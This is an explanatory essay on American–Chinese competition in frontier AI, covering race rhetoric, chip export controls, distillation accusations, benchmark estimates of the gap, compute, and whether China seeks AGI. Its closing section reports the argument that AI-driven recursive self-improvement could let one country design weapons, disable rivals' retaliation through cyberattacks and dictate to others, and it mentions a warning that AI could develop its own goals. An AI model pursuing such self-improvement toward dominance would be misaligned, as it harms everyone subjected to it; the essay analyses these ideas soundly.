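# Why American policymakers care which country leads in frontier AI, and who benefits from the race framing

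## The countries, companies and policies involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. American officials of both parties have said since the late 2010s that the United States must stay ahead of China in building them, and they have said it more urgently since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that could compete with American ones.

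In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that month that if America fell behind China on AI it would "fall behind everywhere", naming the economy, the military, science and education. He was more worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and said China must not get there first.

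Republicans start from the same premise. Ted Cruz of Texas, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, called a hearing in May 2025 titled "Winning the AI Race". In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he advised the country to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused for the sake of safety, its people might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Vance's remark in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* to dispute the thinking behind it. In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three senior Trump officials wrote that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and has to win it,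 as it won the space race.

This language is a race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. Politicians who use it can still disagree about policy. Schumer wanted legislation and public investment, while Cruz wanted fewer rules. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wants American frontier AI to be "the best in the world" but also wants safeguards, citing the rules on nuclear weapons and new aircraft. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reports that Hickenlooper doubts the country needs unlimited "recursive learning". He appears to mean recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster.

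### Models, chips and export controls

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the numbers until the model predicts the data well. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Engineers do not program its abilities one at a time, and the same model can draft a contract, write software or look for weaknesses in someone else's software. This range of uses is why arguments about trade, espionage and war can all involve the same commercial product.

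Training and running such models takes computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from thousands of advanced chips working together in data centers. A developer with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known of these chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work, the heads of a federal commission on AI, warned in 2021 that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips. This dependence makes the United States vulnerable, but chips are also its main source of leverage over China, which relies on foreign suppliers for the best ones.

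The United States uses export controls to restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. Sellers need a license from the Commerce Department, which can refuse it. The rules also cover foreign goods that depend on American technology, so they reach chips from Taiwan. The restrictions on tools make it harder for China to produce the chips it can't buy. Printing the finest circuits requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which Arbel and Tokson name as one of the few technologies in which a lead has lasted for decades. That lead depends on factories, capital and craft knowledge, none of which a competitor can download. Limiting China's access to advanced American AI technology is "a rare area of bipartisan agreement", according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026), although Nvidia and some of Trump's own advisers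 have argued for selling China more chips.

A finished model is a set of computer files, and its owner decides who may have them. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, keeps its leading models closed. Customers send in questions over the internet and get answers back, and the company can watch for misuse or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, and the developer cannot take the release back once copies are out. A small firm can adapt such a model without depending on a supplier, a bank or a ministry can keep sensitive data on its own machines, and academics can study the model's workings directly. The White House gave these reasons for encouraging open models and added that they have "geostrategic value", since they could become world standards in parts of business and research.

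A developer can use a closed model's answers to copy some of its abilities. In a process called distillation, the developer sends the stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies openly do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is over doing it to a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic, an American developer, has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation on an industrial scale. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they measure traffic, not how much the Chinese models gained from it. Arbel and Tokson also point out that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, because the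 web is full of text that ChatGPT wrote, and V3 could have learned to use the name from that text.

### The companies and the Chinese Communist Party

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models, and Google makes the Gemini models. All five are commercial companies, and they sometimes clash with the government. Early in 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's role in military work, the Pentagon declared the company a threat to the American supply chain, using a power it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic then won a court order that blocked a ban on government use of its technology, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*.

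The Chinese companies mentioned most often are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba, a large online retail and cloud computing group. These too are commercial companies, but they have much less money to spend on frontier models than their American counterparts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article sharply critical of the race framing, puts the total Zhipu has raised from investors and its stock market listing at around $2 billion. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

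Chinese firms, however, work in a one-party state. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) stands above the government, and the armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Party. The State Council, China's cabinet, drew up the 2017 national AI plan to meet "the requirements of the CCP Central Committee", as translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) in *Full Translation*. Under the plan, companies choose their own technical approach and lead the development of standards for commercial products, while the government handles planning, security, market regulation and ethical rules. The State Council also wanted "civil-military integration", in which civilian and military researchers share resources and results. An American official thus has some reason to ask whether a Chinese company's work will reach the PLA.

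It is harder to establish how closely the Party directs any one laboratory. The 2017 national plan is a list of aims, now nine years old. Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to bring the country's compute under central control, which a large state project to build AGI would need. The Party seems to direct firms like DeepSeek more through plans, rules and support than through daily command, though nothing in the plan would stop officials from demanding more.

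### From the 2017 plan to Claude Mythos Preview

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates largely from July 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

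The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, delivered its final report in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. They wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that it had to win the competition with China, which they already considered a peer in many areas. They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps another $35 billion to bring advanced chipmaking back to the United States.

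The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer attributes the policy partly to a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers and so uses more compute on each question. OpenAI had shown with its o1 model only four months earlier that this approach worked. DeepSeek's app went to the top of Apple's chart of free downloads, and American politicians were struck by reports of how little the company had spent. Schumer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech on January 27, repeated a comparison others were making to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in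 1957 began the space race. On his first day back, Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that required AI companies to report on safety. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke it.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It called for federal agencies to drop rules that hinder AI, faster permits for data centers, stricter enforcement of the chip controls, and allied countries to build on American technology. It also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests AI models, to examine Chinese frontier models for CCP talking points and censorship.

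In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small number of chosen organizations because it was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell summoned Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the risk of cyberattacks. The Miami Herald reported that days later Bessent praised the model as a leap that would keep America ahead of China, and that he put the lead at three to six months.

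### The worries behind "China must not lead"

Bessent's alarm for the banks and his satisfaction about China, both reactions to the same model, are connected. Officials fear a Chinese lead partly because China, or criminals, might have a model that finds and exploits software flaws before American defenders have anything as good. "Imagine if China or some non-state actor were ahead of us", Bessent said in an interview quoted in Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*.

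A separate fear is that, in a war, the PLA would plan, aim and decide faster than American forces, or field weapons they could not match. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, told a hearing in June 2026 that the nation that leads in AI will "command the high ground in military power" (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

Others are concerned about democracy. The CCP already uses AI for surveillance and repression at home, which Schmidt and Work called "a chilling precedent", and if China led in AI, it could spread those methods and the norms that go with them. Banks seemed to have a similar concern when he spoke of "a moral race", as quoted in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026).

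Vance's phrase about "P.R.C.-mediated A.I." points to dependence on foreign models. If people, companies and governments came to rely on Chinese systems for information and daily work, the CCP might be able to shape the answers they get, see the data they send or cut off the service. Sacks has described victory as a world that runs on American technology.

Officials often voice several of these worries in one sentence, usually with jobs and economic growth added. Schumer's fear about AGI bears on all of them. If the first country to build AGI gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly, a Chinese lead would bring the hacking, the military defeat, the loss of democracy and the dependence together, and permanently. If AGI would give no such advantage, each worry needs its own evidence.

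## What it means to lead in AI, and how large the American lead is

When Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, he meant model capability, or what the best American models can do that the best Chinese ones can't yet. A country can also lead in compute, in adoption at home (how widely its own firms, offices and armed forces use AI) or in use abroad (how much of the world relies on its models and chips). Sacks describes victory as a world that runs on American technology. This is a lead in use abroad, which the United States could fail to achieve while still building the best models.

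Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) divides the competition into four "fronts": intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (whether a country stays politically stable while AI changes its economy). Anthropic regards compute as an essential input to all four rather than a separate front. The company ranks intelligence first, partly because it expects better models to win more customers at home and abroad. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply around the world.

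In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that national power comes more from diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, than from inventing it first. Steam engines, electricity and computers raised productivity only after thousands of firms had reorganized their work around them. That took decades and large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to different industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American manufacturing. In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to pull ahead because it excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, which Ding attributes to computing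 spreading more widely through the American economy.

If Ding is right about AI, a gap of a few months between two models matters much less than training engineers. This doesn't necessarily favor China, since Ding has also argued that observers overrate Chinese technological power when they count inventions and overlook how slowly new technology spreads through much of the Chinese economy.

Ding's cases concern economic growth over decades, but some American worries concern things that could happen in days. A small team with an exceptional hacking model could do damage even if no factory or hospital had adopted it. Anthropic also expects a government to be able to deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". The diffusion argument is therefore much stronger for the economy than for espionage or cyberattack.

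### How testers turn a gap into months

Testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. Converting a difference in scores into a time lag, such as "eight months behind", takes a further step. CAISI (2026) took that step for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that was then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. In April 2026 the office ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and weighted the five fields equally.

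CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from the people who design school exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A statistical program finds the model abilities (θ) and task difficulties (δ) that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI set the scale so that a 200-point gain triples the odds.

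If a model solves 50% of a set of tasks, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 200 points better has odds of 3 to 1, so it solves 75% of them, and a model 400 points better has odds of 9 to 1, so it solves 90%. On harder tasks, where the first model succeeds only 10% of the time, a 200-point improvement raises the rate to 25%.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of a little under 30 points. On tasks that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about three-quarters of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 Pro had caught up with, which was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier by OpenAI.

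Eight months is thus the age of the American model that V4 Pro matched. It is not a forecast of when China will catch up, since American developers keep improving their models. The figure also depends on how fast they improve. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. An 8-point gap would take the best developers about seven months to cover at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

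### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates since April 2026 put the gap at about two to eight months. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models have been Chinese. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index from the same company, designed for comparisons over time. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the exam method to a model from the company formerly called Zhipu.

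| Source | Model behind the frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Mozilla | best open-weight models, September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
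| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |

The first two rows cover the same model, so the difference between them must come from how it was measured, and much of it comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, and 46% to 79% on a private set of abstract puzzles. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared only about two months behind.

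*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also finds that open models are further behind on private tests, by 8 to 10 months compared with 4 to 6 on public ones. The public gap may be smaller because developers tuned their models to those tests or because the questions slipped into the training data. Some public tests are also so easy that two models can both score 97% even if one is much stronger. But private tests may measure different skills, and outsiders can't rerun them. CAISI answers to an administration that has promised to win the race, but it committed to its tests before it saw any results, so it is hard to argue that it picked the ones that flattered American models. For judging what a model can do on unfamiliar work, CAISI's figure of eight months is better evidence than DeepSeek's figure of two.

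The measured gap also depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, but at a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because developers improve their models in jumps. If a new closed model jumps well past the level that an open one later reaches, the count starts on the day of that model's release, although a smooth trend line would have crossed that level earlier. Methods that look back to the first matching model therefore tend to give shorter gaps than methods that use a trend.

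The measured size of the American lead can change within weeks. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and Raschka found that it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* traces several cycles since 2023 in which closed models pulled ahead and open models then narrowed the gap.

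A measurement taken just after a Chinese release will therefore look alarming, as happened in July 2026. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up in frontier AI, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 was still 95 days behind by Raschka's count when its weights came out.

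The gap also varies by field. In cybersecurity, Barry's October study for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag than Epoch's overall estimate of four months. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, however, found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cybersecurity and six overall, so the testers disagree on whether cybersecurity is China's weakest field. Moonshot also deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), so a low cybersecurity score may now reflect a developer's caution.

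Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model ahead of the best Chinese one by a much smaller-sounding 2.7% in 2026. It took the scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The top ratings there are around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and voters prefer the stronger model roughly 56% of the time. The percentage has little meaning because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to about 1.6% without any change in the models. The votes also measure which answer people like, often on questions that both models can handle.

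### Unreleased models, closed models and single companies

All these figures leave out models that have not been publicly released. CAISI's eight-month estimate, for example, excluded the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. In a later CAISI comparison, Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic did sell to the public, and 42% for GLM-5.2. Public models are the right comparison for a business choosing a supplier, but an official who wants to know what the American government could use, or what an attacker might steal, has to count unreleased models too. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which outsiders have no good way of testing.

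Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for Chinese ones. Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are generally moving that way. If they do, measurements of open-weight models will overstate the American lead. There is little sign of a large error so far. On Epoch AI's index in April, a preview of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 152. American companies release open models too, but the best of these in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier, twice as far behind as Kimi.

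Very few companies hold the American lead. In July Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, a newsletter article, ranked developers by their best model and put the Chinese company Moonshot third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of Musk's company, Meta and Google. In October Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. A national lead that depends on one or two firms could disappear if those firms fell behind, even if the rest of the American industry kept improving.

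The evidence supports an American lead in public models of roughly three to eight months during 2026. Estimates in the upper half of that range come from better but older tests than those in the lower half.

### Compute, electricity and factories

The American lead is much larger in compute. Anthropic cites a projection, based on company plans, that Huawei, the best-known Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in this figure because it competes with Chinese developers and uses the figure to argue that export controls work and that Congress and the administration should tighten them.

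The 4% figure also compares the yearly output of two companies, not the compute available in two countries. It leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would widen the gap. It also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own, and those they smuggle in or rent in foreign data centers, all of which would narrow it. Anthropic itself complains at length about such loopholes. It quotes another study, which estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. That is still a large advantage, but less than half of the 25 to 1 implied by the Huawei comparison.

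More compute has not produced a proportionate lead in capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24, roughly one eighty-sixth as much, for Kimi K2.5, released the following January. The two models have practically the same score on Epoch's index. Epoch labels the Grok estimate speculative, but the difference would be large even if the estimate were several times too high. A developer that comes later can use published methods, better algorithms and, in some cases, distillation. Anthropic attributes the small gap in capability partly to distillation and evasion of the chip controls, and argues that more compute still helps a company find better algorithms first. The Grok comparison doesn't refute this, because it concerns the compute needed to reach a level that someone else has already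 reached.

China is ahead in electricity, which data centers need in large amounts. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States, and Anthropic lists "abundant and cheap energy" among China's strengths. Plentiful power lets Chinese companies run more of their less efficient chips, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. For now, the chip supply seems to constrain China more than electricity does. American developers have the chips but often struggle to find enough power.

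Chinese factories also use far more automation than American ones. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half of the world's total, and about 34,000 in the United States. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and have nothing to do with frontier AI, so the count is better evidence of China's readiness to use AI in manufacturing than of its present use. In 2025 China's State Council launched an "AI Plus" initiative, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027. Ding's work is a reason to doubt that a central plan will be enough to meet that target.

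### The best model against the widest use

Suppose one country's best model succeeds at 75% of the tasks people give it, but firms use it for only a fifth of the work that would suit it. Another country's best model succeeds at 50%, and firms use it for three-fifths of that work. AI then completes 15% of the suitable work in the first country and 30% in the second. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model 200 points behind on CAISI's scale can do twice as much for its country's economy.

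Some people who buy and build these systems expect open models to take much of the business market. One investor predicted that they would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. According to figures from Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, both open and closed models in September could do jobs that take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models could do jobs that take eight to twelve. Interconnects adds that many users still pay for the most intelligent model because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

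The second country also needs enough compute to run its model everywhere, and China's shortage of chips could hurt it most here. A cheap model helps, but not always by much. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

For other purposes, a small difference in ability can outweigh any amount of use. A weaker model can partly compensate by trying again if its answers are easy to check. With a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries. But more attempts don't help with a task it can't do at all, such as finding a flaw that only the stronger model can recognize. The country with the best model might therefore learn of a weakness in everyone's software months before the other, even if the other uses AI more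 widely. It would lead in the sense relevant to Bessent's worry about hacking, while the country with wider use could lead on jobs and growth.

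## Is it a race, and would the winner gain lasting dominance?

Officials who compare AI with the space race imply that AI has the features of a race: a finish line, a rival trying to reach it, and a prize for arriving first. The race to put a person on the Moon had all three. The landing was a clear, public end point, the Soviet Union had been trying to get there too, and most of the prestige went to the country that landed first.

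Most economic competition has no finish line. American and Chinese carmakers compete for customers every year, and one that falls behind can recover with a better car. An arms race has no finish line either. Two states build weapons because each fears what the other is building, and they may go on for decades until they agree to stop or one of them runs out of money. Often neither gains an advantage, because each side's new weapons cancel out the other's.

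Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes two more kinds of contest. In an innovation race, several countries can profit from their own inventions. In a platform race, the country whose technology other people build on does best. Graylin, who has worked in the technology industries of both the US and China, thinks Washington has prepared for a contest with a single winner while Chinese companies compete on inventions and platforms.

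The commercial contest over AI has no obvious finish line. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI products have few network effects, meaning they don't gain much usefulness as more people join, the way a telephone network does. Customers can switch when another model becomes cheaper or better, so a developer that arrives first doesn't secure them for long. They acknowledge that a developer might still keep its customers, for example by being faster or cheaper.

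People who take the race idea most seriously think the race ends at artificial general intelligence (AGI) or at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. They expect the first country to get there to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Whether China is trying to reach AGI first is a separate question from whether getting there first would bring such an advantage.

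### Is China trying to build AGI first?

In public, Chinese officials talk less about reaching AGI than about using AI everywhere, while Americans tend to ask of each new result whether AGI is close. China's main AI policy, the AI Plus initiative, promotes AI in many areas, including manufacturing, scientific research and public services. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan said of China's leaders that AI is "far and away the technology they care the most about". *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes a government preoccupied with adoption and with controlling how people use the technology.

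Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification. They report that most of the influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is imminent and regard today's methods as promising but probably inadequate. They write that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the atomic bomb. The leaders wanted AI to bring growth that no longer depended on cheap exports.

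Six months later AGI did appear in a national plan. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets Chinese policy for 2026 to 2030, promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", as given in English in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The promise takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. In Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, analysts infer from the word "explore" that Beijing isn't convinced that larger models are the only route to AGI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many strong models.

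The rest of the plan is mostly about applying AI. According to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the previous plan treated AI mainly as a frontier research field, while the new one concentrates on productivity and takes many phrases nearly word for word from the AI Plus policy. China's economic planners expect AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output by 2030. The plan thus gives AI a higher priority but puts less emphasis on frontier research, which is hard to reconcile with a state racing to AGI.

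Beijing has also required Chinese companies to seek approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell them. Graylin reports that none appeared to have been sold when he wrote in 2026. A government desperate to reach AGI within a few years would surely take every good chip it could get. Beijing may instead be accepting slower progress now so that Chinese chipmakers have customers and the country depends less on American suppliers later, which makes more sense in a long competition than in a short race to AGI.

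Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, believes all this misses the real policy. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and two national ministries have backed since 2020. In 2023 the city announced measures to pool compute, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Shanghai started its own AGI program in April 2025. The same month, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson argues that Beijing doesn't have to choose between AGI and adoption, because widespread use brings in money and political support while research brings independence from foreign technology.

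Johnson is right that a country can pursue both. But much of his evidence depends on the translation of one Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Anhui province, for example, held a national competition for applications of *tongyong* AI and offered subsidies to winners who set up locally. This looks more like an attempt to attract firms that use large models than a program to build a machine as capable as a person. Qian thinks "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading of the term in 2017 but is a poor reading of the 2026 plan, because the sentence after the one containing the term deals with general-purpose models separately. Johnson acknowledges that Xi didn't use the term in 2018 and finds only a "tacit endorsement" of AGI in the 2025 speech.

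The evidence about Chinese companies is much stronger. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors in May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI. Moonshot also names AGI as a goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate aim. Executives everywhere have reasons to impress investors with such talk, but several Chinese companies are also working toward these goals. In February 2026, MiniMax announced that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian observes that neither called this recursive self-improvement, although American engineers probably would have.

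By the second half of the year, Chinese developers were using the term openly. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an analysis of Chinese statements from November.

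Chinese companies may have a somewhat different goal from American ones. Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, such as robots, rather than from software that rewrites itself in a data center. Qian thinks the shortage of chips encourages this view, and China's many robot factories are another reason to favor it. Progress by that route would take years longer because robots can only practice physical tasks slowly. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, told Thompson that Chinese developers are more serious about AGI than most people believe, but that they see themselves as "fast followers" who will let American companies solve the hardest problems first. That strategy can work if finishing second is nearly as good as finishing first.

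The Party's thinking may be changing. In November 2026 its theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The article shows that ideas familiar from Silicon Valley have reached the Party's theorists, but it isn't clear that these ideas make a race more likely. An official who expects an intelligence explosion has a motive both to get there first and to prevent it. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

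On this evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the government is helping them but hasn't made it the national priority. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in the idea but not yet convinced. It wouldn't take much to convince a government that already fears being left behind. When Xi warned in July 2026 of a "new historical injustice" in AI, he was drawing on a long-standing Chinese narrative about the harm of missing earlier technological revolutions, according to analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026).

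### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Sheehan says Treasury Secretary Bessent has also argued that a superintelligent China could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient.

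The argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes able to do most AI research, so progress speeds up enormously.
2. The country that gets there first pulls further ahead.
3. It turns its lead into overwhelming power before its rival catches up.
4. The rival can't copy or steal the technology, sabotage it, or deter its owner from using it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how proponents think a lead in AI could become lasting dominance. Human researchers limit the pace of AI research today. If AI systems could replace them, a developer could run thousands of copies day and night, and each improvement would make the copies better at finding the next one. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive, because it could be the difference between AI at roughly the human level and AI far above it. The stronger system would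 design new weapons, disable an enemy's ability to retaliate through cyberattacks, and direct robot factories that produce huge numbers of drones and missile interceptors. Its owner could then order every other country to stop developing AI.

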